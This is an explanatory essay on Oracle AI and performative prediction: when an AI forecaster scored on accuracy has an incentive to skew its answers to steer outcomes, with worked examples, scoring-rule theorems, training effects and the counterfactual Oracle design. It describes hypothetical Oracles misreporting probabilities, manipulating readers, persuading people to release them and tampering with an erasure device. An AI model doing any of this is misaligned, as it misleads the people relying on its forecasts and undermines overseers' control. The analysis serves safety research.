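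His objection to the reporting step is more relevant to influence. If a chess computer recommends a move and the player asks why, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If an Oracle gives a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check it. A system designed to solve this problem by choosing explanations that people understand would be choosing its words by their effect on the reader.

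Yudkowsky gave an example, borrowed from a commenter, in which a patient asks an Oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The Oracle says that death is certain and near, and the patient dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Changing the Oracle's goal doesn't necessarily help. A system that aims for an outcome the user would call good might give a false answer that leads there, and one that aims to make the user happy might encourage them to take drugs.

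Karnofsky's argument holds for a route planner but weakens as answers need more explanation. Chat models trained on readers' ratings are not tools in his sense, because this training rewards them for how they affect readers.

Gwern Branwen made a different argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools will lose out to agents. One reason is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process, so removing the overseer becomes more tempting as the program improves. The other reason is that a system learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by limiting itself to giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

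*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, agrees about the economic pressure. It accepts that a superintelligent Oracle with no goals of its own is possible in theory, but expects the most influential systems to be fully autonomous because human feedback is slow and expensive. It also argues that a language model that answers questions in a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are texts. Even if the model's only goal is to reduce future prediction error, the report says, it has an implicit incentive to control the world and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. The report cites earlier work on Oracles for this claim and does not test it.

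The economic arguments explain why developers might stop building Oracles, but they don't show that an Oracle would manipulate anyone. Branwen's argument about learning is more relevant, because a system that practises choosing actions for their results might apply the same skill to its answers. Still, a developer could reward the system for choosing experiments that improve its knowledge without rewarding it for steering readers, which changes the facts themselves.

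### Two Oracles with the same training score

The main argument that an Oracle would have no motive to influence people is that training a system to fit fixed data gives it no incentive to influence what happens. If an Oracle learns from questions whose answers people recorded years ago, its predictions can't change those answers. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, say that such a system will keep acting as if its answers had no effect, even after it is put into use and they do have one.

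Developers often freeze a system's parameters before deploying it, and it then receives no reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call the reward of such a system "a kind of fiction", but a useful one, because the system still behaves as if it were maximising the reward it had in training. In their view, that reward never depended on influencing anyone, except in systems that continue to learn from outcomes their answers have affected, such as a stock forecaster that trains on prices recorded after people have traded on its forecasts.

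Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data can't determine what the system does once its answers matter. None of the training examples show an answer changing an outcome, so several different rules fit them equally well. In the bank example, they give different results:

| The Oracle's rule | Answers on historical data | Answer about the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the effects of answering | Its best estimate | An estimate that leaves out its own influence |
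| Report an estimate that allows for those effects | Its best estimate | 80% or 30%, with no preference |
| Give the answer with the best expected score | Its best estimate | 80% |

The last rule looks dangerous only in the last column. On historical data, an Oracle that follows it finds that answering has no effects, so under a proper scoring rule its best estimate is the highest-scoring answer. All three Oracles would have the same training loss, and testing them on more historical questions wouldn't tell them apart. In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), people at a company face this kind of uncertainty about their general-purpose prediction machine and argue about whether it will learn to make its own predictions come true.

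Rubi and Johannes argue that an Oracle might learn to report honestly because doing so is simpler. An Oracle that maximises its score has to estimate the probabilities and then do further calculations to decide what to report. In training, those calculations never change the answer, so the network doesn't need to learn them. But an Oracle can report honestly and still take its effects into account, as one that follows the middle rule does, and something still has to determine whether it says 80% or 30%. Rubi and Johannes think that an Oracle that ignores all its effects is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train one reliably.

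The simplicity argument seems reasonable for a network that only forecasts. It is weaker for a general model that has already learned to plan and to anticipate readers' reactions for other tasks, because the extra calculations could mostly reuse those abilities. It also doesn't apply when a model is trained on ratings of its own replies. The replies affect the ratings, so the data no longer come only from a world that the model can't influence.

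### What caring only about the current episode removes

Some motives for influence depend on the Oracle caring about its later questions. Rubi and Johannes give two examples. An Oracle that wants the highest total accuracy over its lifetime would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions. One that wants the lowest total error would benefit from getting no more questions. Either might give a worse answer today to steer people towards the future it prefers. Both Oracles would fit historical data perfectly, as long as the answers in that data had no effect on which questions came next.

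An episodic Oracle has neither motive. It gains nothing from making users ask easier questions, which removes one of the two dangers that Genewein and colleagues describe.

The incentive to influence the outcome of the current question remains, as in the earlier share forecast. The Oracle in the bank example would prefer 80% even if it cared about nothing after the end of the episode. The Oracle in the escape model would still choose e if release increased its reward before the episode ended. The length of the episode therefore matters a lot. An Oracle forecasting tomorrow's share price has one day to gain reward by influencing the outcome, while one forecasting a country's population in ten years has ten years, even though each forecast is a single episode.

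Rubi and Johannes see one reason for optimism in the fact that an Oracle acts through people's reactions, since people who learn that their plan will end badly usually drop it. Predictions that come true because people act on them should therefore tend to describe outcomes those people like. But this fails when each person does best by doing what the others do. If an Oracle predicts falling share prices, every investor has a reason to sell, although they would all have been better off if nobody had.

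An Oracle might get a chance to influence an outcome after forecasting it. For example, someone might ask about interest rates while its forecast of house prices is still open. An Oracle that aims for the best expected score at the time of each answer has no further reason to influence house prices. But if it aims for its forecasts to prove right in hindsight, it could use its answer about interest rates to help make the house price forecast come true. We can't tell from historical data which aim an Oracle has, because the data contain no cases where a later answer could affect an earlier forecast.

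Influence could even extend across episodes if the Oracle reasons in an unusual way, treating its own choice as evidence of what other copies of itself will choose. It might then give a slightly worse answer now, because doing so would suggest the other copies were making similar sacrifices that helped it. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce Oracles that consider only what their own answers cause, but a clever Oracle that treats its choices as evidence would behave identically on the training data.

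Making a learner short-sighted is also harder than it sounds. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a repeated game in which a learner chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its current reward by 0.5 but raised its next reward by 1. Always cooperating would average 0 per round, and always defecting would average −0.5. The researchers set the learners to count only the current round's reward, which should have led them to defect.

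With plain training, the learners did not cooperate. With population-based training they often did, even when selection came after every round and so used no longer a time horizon than the learners did. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in three of five runs even without selection among learners, with the learner continuing to cooperate about 80% to 90% of the time. The learner tended to repeat its previous move, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the reward for having cooperated in the round before. Q-learning credited that reward to the current move.

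An Oracle that keeps learning while in use could develop a similar habit. Suppose it regularly forecasts calm markets, and its forecasts help keep them calm. Today's forecast then scores well partly because yesterday's helped keep markets calm, and training strengthens the tendency to forecast calm, although nobody rewarded the Oracle for looking beyond a single day.

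## What does an Oracle scored on accuracy report when its answer changes the outcome?

Suppose an Oracle chooses answers to maximize its expected score and knows how people will react to each one. Its designers reward it only by a proper scoring rule, so it gains nothing from money, power or release. Its report then depends on how its answers change the outcome, as described by a reaction function f. If the Oracle announces that an event has probability p, then f(p) is the event's probability once people have heard the announcement.

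For tomorrow's rain, f is flat, because f(p) is the same whatever the Oracle announces. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple shapes for cases where the announcement matters. In the first, called drift, the probability moves towards the forecast:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b

Here b is the probability of the event without an announcement, and α is the strength of the Oracle's influence, between 0 and 1. Inflation forecasts can behave like this. In the other shape, called reversion, a confident forecast pushes the probability back towards 0.5, for example when supporters don't bother to vote because their candidate seems sure to win.

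### When a correct public prediction exists

Reversion is a problem even for a forecaster whose only motive is honesty. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. By the paper's formula, publishing 80% lowers the chance to 69%. If the forecaster allows for this and publishes 69% instead, fewer supporters stay at home and the chance is 76%. Publishing 76% makes it 72%. Grunberg and Modigliani recall in *Reflexive Prediction* that this kind of endless regress originally led people to believe that correct public prediction in the social sciences might be impossible.

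The regress in this example converges to 73.4%, which remains accurate after the forecaster publishes it. Such a prediction is a fixed point of the reaction function, f(p) = p. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, proved that f always has at least one fixed point if it is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

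*Performative Prediction* (2023) presents Simon's argument as a graph of f, which gives the resulting probability for each forecast. The forecast is on the horizontal axis, the resulting probability is on the vertical axis, and the two are equal along the diagonal. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve can't be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0 or above it at a forecast of 1. If the curve is continuous, it must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and any such point is a correct public prediction. With more than two outcomes, the same result follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem.

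Without continuity there may be no correct prediction at all. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a stylised example from the Covid pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast above one half is therefore wrong because no outbreak follows, and any other forecast is wrong because one does. (A forecast for each policy separately would avoid the problem.)

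Real governments are less mechanical. If the chance of distancing rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 45% to 55%, announcing 50% is correct. But a forecaster who started at 51% and kept revising the forecast to match the resulting probability would go to 40%, then alternate between 100% and 0% forever, never reaching the fixed point at 50%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that the 1954 work considered whether a correct predictor exists, but not how to compute one.

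The theorem also applies less widely than it seems to. Using a general model of markets under uncertainty, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Why the best-scoring report is usually wrong

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forecaster who wants the best score would not, in general, report a fixed point, meaning a prediction that still matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been made. This holds even when there is exactly one fixed point.

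For example, say a start-up has a 60% chance of raising the money it needs, and investors' reactions move that chance three tenths of the way towards whatever the Oracle announces. This is drift with b = 0.6 and α = 0.3:

f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p

The only fixed point is 0.6. Under squared error, the expected loss is still the event's uncertainty plus a penalty for misreporting, but both terms now depend on the report:

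f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

| Report | Resulting probability | Uncertainty | Misreporting penalty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| 0.65 | 0.615 | 0.2368 | 0.0012 | 0.2380 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.2350 | 0.0028 | 0.2378 |
| 0.75 | 0.645 | 0.2290 | 0.0110 | 0.2400 |

The total simplifies to 0.42 − 0.54p + 0.4p², which is lowest at p = 0.54/0.8 = 0.675. The Oracle therefore announces 67.5%, although it calculates that the true chance will be 62.25%. It overstates the start-up's chances because a higher forecast makes success more likely, and a more likely success is easier to predict.

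The honest report loses because a small enough lie always reduces the uncertainty by more than it adds in misreporting penalty. If the Oracle raises its report from 0.60 to 0.61, the penalty is only about 0.00005, since it is the square of the small gap between the report and the resulting probability. The uncertainty falls by about 0.0006, since it changes in direct proportion to the shift.

There are two exceptions. If the fixed point is exactly 0.5, uncertainty is at its peak, so a small shift in probability hardly changes it. If the reaction function is flat at the fixed point, a small shift in the report doesn't change the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these exceptions almost never arise by chance. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point strictly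 between 0 and 1 is zero. They also prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem altogether. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function has that as its only fixed point, yet a different report scores better.

Their proof of the latter starts from a world where every announcement comes true, so that f(p) = p. The Oracle would then announce whatever outcome distribution scores best. Weakening the announcement's influence very slightly leaves a single fixed point. The score also changes only slightly, so the Oracle still prefers its old announcement, even though that announcement is no longer quite true.

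The size of the lie depends heavily on how strong the influence is. Here b is still 0.6, so an honest Oracle would announce 0.6 in every row of this table.

| Influence α | Best-scoring report | Resulting probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.053 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Once the influence reaches one half, the Oracle reports that success is certain. The error then shrinks again as the influence grows, but only because the report pushes the outcome closer to what it predicts. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would rate an Oracle with an influence of 0.8 above one with an influence of 0.5, even though the first Oracle changed the outcome more.

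When forecasts are self-defeating, the Oracle errs in the other direction. In the election example, the honest forecast is 73.4%. An Oracle that optimises only for accuracy would instead report about 68%, which scores best because it brings out more of the favourite's supporters and raises the favourite's true chance of winning to 76%.

### A bank run, and the pull towards extremes

When there are several fixed points, the Oracle's choice can matter far more than a few percentage points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after the forecast is

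f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The newspaper could honestly forecast a 10% or a 90% chance of a run. The expected squared errors are as follows.

| Report | Resulting probability of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

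An Oracle limited to honest reports would be indifferent between reporting a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of a run. An Oracle free to misreport announces that a run is certain, and the bank then has a 94.6% chance of one. Its best report on the calm side would be about 3%, with an expected loss of 0.078. It therefore chooses a probably ruined bank over a probably sound one to lower its expected loss by 0.024, a difference that arises from small details of the curve and doesn't include the depositors' losses.

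The logarithmic rule leads to a similar result as squared error. It scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and it is the basis of the loss that developers use to train language models. Its penalty for false certainty has no limit, so the Oracle would never announce that a run is certain. It would announce a probability of about 97%, and the actual chance of a run would be about 94%.

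Under either rule, the middle fixed point has the worst score of the three. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between others, or is a mixture of them, never has the best score. With two outcomes, the best fixed point is always the highest or the lowest, because a forecaster who reports honestly earns g(p), where g is the convex function that defines the rule, and a curve that bends upwards is highest at one of its ends.

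Heitzig gives an example in which an Oracle tells a founder her start-up's chance of success, and the answer changes that chance. If the Oracle announces 10%, 80% or 90%, the chance becomes the number announced, so all three answers are equally accurate. Their expected squared-error losses are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09, so an Oracle choosing among them to maximise its score would never say 80%. It would say 10% or 90%, and so largely determine whether the founder succeeds, for reasons unrelated to her question.

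### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

A designer can choose among infinitely many proper scoring rules, and some tempt the Oracle less than others. When the best report p lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives its error exactly:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g′(p)/g″(p)

The designer can't control f′(p), the steepness of the reaction function. The ratio g′/g″ comes from the scoring rule. For squared error, this ratio is p − 0.5, so the error in the first start-up example is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525, as before.

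This formula also shows that the choice of g matters, because two rules that are equivalent for a weather forecaster can give very different results for an Oracle that people listen to. Armstrong and O'Rorke's recipe with g(p) = p² gives a reward of F² minus the squared error, where F is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They dropped the F² for an Oracle without influence. When the Oracle does have influence, the F² term rewards it for making the event happen. An Oracle rewarded by the full formula would announce that the start-up is certain to succeed, instead of giving it a 67.5% chance.

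Oesterheld and colleagues turn the formula into a general bound. If the reaction function's steepness never exceeds L, the error is at most L times the size of g′/g″. Under squared error with two outcomes, the error can't exceed L/2. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and its distance from the best report is at most the error bound divided by 1 − L. In the start-up example, this gives 0.0525/0.7 = 0.075, which is exactly the distance between the best report, 0.675, and the fixed point, 0.6.

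For two outcomes, the designer can make the error as small as they like by using an exponential function, g(p) = e^(Kp), with a large enough K. The ratio g′/g″ is then 1/K everywhere. With K = 30, the start-up Oracle would announce 61.4% and the true chance would be 60.4%.

However, this makes the stakes very uneven. The penalty for a given misreport grows in proportion to e^(Kp), so with K = 30 it is about 150 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. If the reaction function could be as steep as 1, keeping the error to one percentage point would take K = 100, and the ratio would be about 17 million. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half. A trained model would probably learn to forecast well only where the stakes were high. The researchers also prove that every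 rule with such a guarantee has uneven stakes, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

The exponential rule also doesn't remove the preference between fixed points. It gives a higher score when the event is likely, so the Oracle would choose the fixed point near a 90% chance of a bank run. A mirror-image rule would make it choose the one near 10%. Designers might like that, but the Oracle would then have an incentive to bring about a particular outcome, and they would have to know in advance which outcome to favour for every question.

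With three or more outcomes, even this remedy fails. For any given steepness of the reaction function, there is an error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. Each three-outcome forecast can be drawn as a point on a triangular map, where the height of the surface above a point is the expected score for reporting that forecast honestly. The expected score for any report is then the height, above the true probabilities, of a flat plane that touches the surface at the reported point. The plane is nearly level along a contour line, so an Oracle can misreport in that direction and lose almost none of its expected score. If readers react to the misreport by shifting the true probabilities uphill, the Oracle scores better by misreporting. With two outcomes, the map is a line, so the Oracle has no contour to move along.

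The guaranteed error is small, though. The construction in the proof gives an error of roughly 0.013 times the steepness when the steepness is low. The theorem shows that designers can't eliminate the error by choosing a different rule, but a good rule might keep it modest.

Boeken and colleagues drop the limit on steepness and reach a harsher conclusion. Under very mild conditions, they show, no useful scoring rule makes correct forecasts optimal for every possible reaction to the forecast, even if a correct forecast always exists. For a single event, their argument works as follows. Suppose that announcing exactly 0.8 makes the event's probability 0.9, while any other announcement leaves it at 0.5. The only correct forecast is 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. Announcing 0.8 has an expected squared error of only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1² = 0.10, so the Oracle announces 0.8 even though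 it is incorrect. For any other standard rule, one could construct a similar example in which a particular incorrect forecast makes the event easy to predict and the correct forecast leaves it hard to predict.

This doesn't contradict the positive result for two outcomes, because that result requires the designer to know how steep the reaction function can be. Readers are unlikely to react to 0.8 completely differently from 0.79 unless they use a threshold, as when a government acts once a forecast crosses a published level or a lender refuses anyone below a certain score. An Oracle that knows the threshold can aim for either side of it.

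### How large are the errors?

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five possible outcomes under the squared-error rule. They generated 1,000 random reaction functions and computed the best-scoring report for 948 of them. They stopped the other 52 runs because they took more than two minutes.

The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities, was 0.100, with quartiles of 0.042, 0.076 and 0.138. An error of 0.1 could mean that the Oracle overstates one outcome by nine percentage points and understates each of the other four by about two. The reports were further from the fixed point, by 0.152 on average, because announcing a wrong forecast also changed the true probabilities.

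The error depended at least as much on the location of the fixed point as on the strength of the influence. It had a correlation of 0.41 with the fixed point's distance from five equal probabilities, and 0.31 with the steepness of the reaction function. An Oracle can gain more when some outcomes are already more likely than others. The theoretical bounds were close to the actual errors for two outcomes when the steepness was at most one half, but they were typically very loose for five outcomes.

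Sizeable errors are common in this one simple family of cases, but the figures probably overstate what happens with most real questions. In the simulation, the Oracle's announcement alone determined the outcome's probabilities, through a random table of numbers. Few forecasters have so much influence, and an Oracle with little influence has little reason to misreport. The simulated Oracle also knew exactly how its announcement would change the probabilities, whereas a real one would have to guess how its readers would respond. None of the work discussed here measured this kind of misreporting in a deployed forecasting system.

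### Training that leads back to fixed points

All these results assume that the Oracle chooses the report that scores best after accounting for the report's own effect on the outcome. In the theory of performative prediction, such a report is called performatively optimal. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider another standard from the same theory. A report is performatively stable if no other report would have scored better against the probability that this report brought about. In the start-up example, 0.675 is optimal but not stable, because reporting it makes the probability 0.6225, and a report of 0.6225 would have scored better against that probability. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

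The difference between fixed points and performatively optimal reports can be modeled as a game between two players. One chooses the report and wants it to match a belief about the outcome. The other chooses the belief and wants it to match what will happen after the report. If they choose at the same time, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the reporting player chooses first and can count on the other to adjust the belief in response, it will choose the performatively optimal report.

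Developers can use several familiar procedures to seek a stable forecast. The simplest is repeated retraining. They deploy a forecast, collect the outcomes, fit a new forecast to them and deploy that. Starting from 0.675, the start-up forecast goes to 0.6225, then 0.607, then 0.602, and settles at 0.6. Retraining always settles if the reaction function's steepness stays below 1. In the Covid example with the smooth response, where the steepness is 10, the forecast swings between extremes.

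Ordinary gradient descent works similarly, because each update treats the recorded outcome as fixed. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a forum post accompanying the 2023 paper, describes this as a "stop-gradient" placed before the outcome's probabilities.

Other training methods remove this protection. Policy gradients, which make a system repeat whatever earned it more reward, lead to performatively optimal reports, as does estimating the average score of each possible report and choosing the report with the highest. Even with ordinary gradient descent, developers who choose between training setups by total score can favour one that learns to influence outcomes, as in the selection experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that a model trained with the right incentives may still pursue a different objective on new questions.

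No-regret learning is another way to get honest forecasts. A learner's regret is how much worse it scored than a rival would have on the same outcomes. The rival knows what the learner announced, and so the probability this produced, but not the outcome itself. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learner's average regret vanishes over time if and only if its average forecasting error does. If the rival were instead scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have produced, the learner would have to match the rival's influence as well, and would end up with performatively optimal reports.

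A prediction market can do the same by dividing the influence among traders. In the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, each trader submits a forecast, the market publishes an average weighted by the traders' capital, and only that average affects the event. A trader with 1% of the capital has 1% of the influence, and the bound on its error shrinks by the same factor. If 100 equal traders forecast the start-up's success, each would announce about 60.04%, compared with 67.5% for a single Oracle. The result applies to an equilibrium but doesn't show that one exists. It also requires every trader to be small, since one large trader could pull the published forecast away from the truth.

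### Honest answers chosen by accident

Retraining makes the forecasts accurate, but when there are several fixed points, the first forecast determines which one the Oracle reaches. In the bank example, retraining from any forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and from any forecast above 0.6 to 0.9. If the newspaper first forecasts a 59% chance of failure, the bank will probably survive, and if it first forecasts 61%, the bank will probably fail. The final forecast will be perfectly accurate in either case. The first forecast may depend only on how developers initialised the model, or on last year's data about a different bank.

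Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than a choice made for the score, because the system isn't steering the outcome towards any goal. That seems right for an Oracle that answers many unrelated questions. Accidents would push different outcomes in different directions, whereas a score-maximising Oracle would push all of them towards whatever is easiest to predict. However, this doesn't protect the depositors, and anyone who can influence the starting point could influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such an Oracle only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. Heitzig would instead have the Oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule chosen in advance.

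Honesty doesn't guarantee a good score either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that a predictor can pass a very demanding calibration test, in which its forecasts match the outcomes they produce across every group one could check, and still have the worst possible expected loss. Suppose, for example, that each event's probability becomes whatever the predictor announces. Always announcing 50% is then perfectly honest, but it makes every event a coin toss, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Any other announcement would have a lower expected error.

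### Charging only for the error

Boeken and colleagues propose changing the Oracle's loss function. Squared-error loss includes a term for the event's uncertainty, so the Oracle can score better by making the outcome more certain. Their method removes this term and leaves only the divergence between the forecast and the probability it produces. For a yes-or-no event, the divergence is (p − f(p))², where p is the forecast and f(p) is the resulting probability. This is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else, so an honest report is optimal whenever one exists.

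The asker doesn't know f(p), however, and a single outcome can't reveal it. The method therefore needs several independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. If the event happens in a share s of n cases, the charge is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in s, so that on average the charge equals the true divergence. This works with as few as two cases. Suppose the Oracle announces 0.675 for two similar start-ups, and each then has a 62.25% chance of success. The charge is 0.106 if both succeed, 0.456 if both fail and −0.219 if only one succeeds. The probability-weighted average is 0.0028, which equals the misreporting penalty in the first table. If the Oracle announced 0.6, the average charge would be zero.

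Boeken and colleagues point out that the number of cases and the noise don't affect which report is best on average. But they would matter a great deal in training. With two cases, the score typically varies by about 0.24, more than eighty times the average penalty for this lie, so a learner would need thousands of rounds to detect the penalty. More cases per forecast would help. A hospital or an insurer could supply them if it gave many similar people the same forecast and their outcomes were independent.

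A particular bank run or election happens only once, so n = 1, the formula divides by zero, and the method can't score the forecast. A single announcement about such a public event also reaches everyone involved and is most likely to change what happens. Where the method does apply, it doesn't penalize any fixed point, so an Oracle asked about many identical banks would have no reason to prefer forecasting a 10% chance of a run over a 90% chance if both were fixed points.

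## Does rewarding only unread answers remove the motive to manipulate?

A proper scoring rule fails when an Oracle's answer changes the outcome that decides its score. To avoid this, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed rewarding the Oracle only when nobody reads its answer. They call this design a counterfactual Oracle because people usually do read the answer, but the Oracle forecasts what would happen if they didn't.

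An episode has five steps:

1. The asker puts a question about a quantity F that people can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The Oracle gives an answer, o, which a machine stores out of sight.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Suppose it does so 1% of the time.
4. After an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits three months, takes the share price from a source that the designers chose in advance, and rewards the Oracle according to its accuracy.
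5. Without an erasure, the operators shut the Oracle down at once with a reward of zero. Only then does the asker read the answer.

If the operators always shut the Oracle down without a reward, it would gain nothing by manipulating anyone or by answering well. It has a reason to be accurate because they occasionally erase its answer unread and reward it for accuracy.

### Why release earns nothing

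The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. If an erasure has probability ε, the expected reward for the answer o is

ε × E(S(F, o) | erasure) + (1 − ε) × 0

where E stands for the average and the bar means "given". The second term is zero whatever the asker does after reading the answer. The factor ε lowers the reward for every answer in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. Under squared error, the expected reward becomes

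−ε × [Var(F | erasure) + (E(F | erasure) − o)²]

The variance measures how uncertain F is when nobody has read the answer. An Oracle that people listen to can normally improve its score by making the outcome more certain, but an answer that nobody reads changes neither the variance nor the average of F. The Oracle can therefore reduce only the squared gap, which it does by answering o = E(F | erasure).

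The same calculation applies to e, the text that persuades people to release the Oracle. If the asker reads e, the release comes after the episode has ended with a reward of zero. If the device erases e, nobody reads it, and the automatic system scores it as a forecast, which is probably very inaccurate. The Oracle therefore does better with an honest forecast.

This also changes the bank example, where an Oracle rewarded for accuracy announced that a run was certain and made it 94.6% likely. If the chance of a run is 5% when nobody publishes a forecast, a counterfactual Oracle reports 5%. Publishing that answer raises the chance to only 8.5% under the same reaction function. In the Covid example, where every public forecast of an outbreak proved false, a counterfactual Oracle still has one best answer, which is that an outbreak is coming, because nobody would impose distancing without a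 forecast.

The random device needs as much protection as the scoring system. Squared-error rewards are never above zero, and an answer that people read earns zero, so the Oracle does at least as well when its answer is read as when the device erases it. If the designers add a constant to make every score positive, the Oracle does better after an erasure. In either case it would gain by influencing the device. The device's draw also has to be independent of the question, because if answers were erased mostly in quiet weeks, the Oracle would learn to forecast quiet weeks.

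Armstrong and O'Rourke extend the reward to episodes with many questions, by adding the scores together, and to questions where the Oracle names the most likely outcome and gives its probability. For the second kind, the choice of formula matters. Suppose three companies have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of being the week's best performer. With the convex function g(o) = o² from their general recipe, the Oracle's expected reward is 0.25 for naming the favourite and reporting 50%, compared with 0.09 and 0.04 for the others. Under plain squared error, its expected losses would be 0.25, 0.21 and 0.16, so it would name the least likely company, because it can be more certain that this company won't win.

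### The design as a diagram

Everitt and colleagues used their causal influence diagrams to check the scheme. Unlike an ordinary Oracle, a counterfactual one can never affect the world in an episode where the world affects its reward:

| Episode | Can the answer affect the world? | Does the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual Oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
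| Counterfactual Oracle, answer erased | No | Yes |

In an erased episode, the Oracle would still benefit from a more predictable world, but it has no way to bring one about.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues use a diagram called a twin network to show two versions of the world, the actual one and a counterfactual one in which nobody reads the answer. The answer affects the actual world, but the reward depends on the counterfactual one. No chain of arrows leads from the actual world to the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence the actual world.

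The diagrams are reliable only if the influences they leave out are really absent. If a technician glances at an erased answer, or the automatic system's records leak to traders, the answer can affect the world in an episode where the Oracle is also rewarded. The analysis also assumes that the Oracle considers only what its answer causes. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post announcing the design, pointed out that an Oracle might instead treat its own answer as evidence about what similar Oracles had already done. Giving a harmful answer could then raise its estimate of the chance that one of them would free it before it was shut down.

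### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its input identified the company, and it had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. If nobody read the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and a company that would have made x made 0.7x + 0.6o instead, where o was the forecast.

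If a company would make a profit of 6 with no forecast from the Oracle, a fully trained counterfactual Oracle forecasts 6. When people read this forecast, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast o that was still right after publication would have to satisfy o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives o = 10.5.

| Profit if nobody reads the forecast | Counterfactual Oracle's forecast | Profit once people read it | Forecast that would come true |
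|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 19.5 | 26.25 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

As the network trained, its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on forecasts that people read did not. If questions about all the companies are equally common, the formula implies that the mean squared error on read forecasts settles at about 19, so a typical read forecast is off by more than 4.

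An Oracle with the same network but rewarded for accuracy on read forecasts would learn to forecast 10.5, and the company would then make 10.5. The forecast would look perfect to an auditor, even though it had raised the profit by 75%. The counterfactual Oracle's forecast raises the profit by only 30%, but it looks inaccurate. An asker who knew the reaction formula could correct each forecast by multiplying it by 1.3, but few real askers know how their market will respond.

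The experiment shows that the mathematics works in a simple program. It can't show whether the design would restrain an Oracle that was trying to manipulate people, because this network couldn't plan and its only output was a number.

### What erasures cost

The learning curve in the experiment counts only erased episodes, because the network learned nothing from the others. If the device erases 1% of answers, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 episodes. An institution that asked one question a day would need 274 years. With a 10% erasure rate, it would need about 27 years but would lose one answer in ten, including some it urgently needed.

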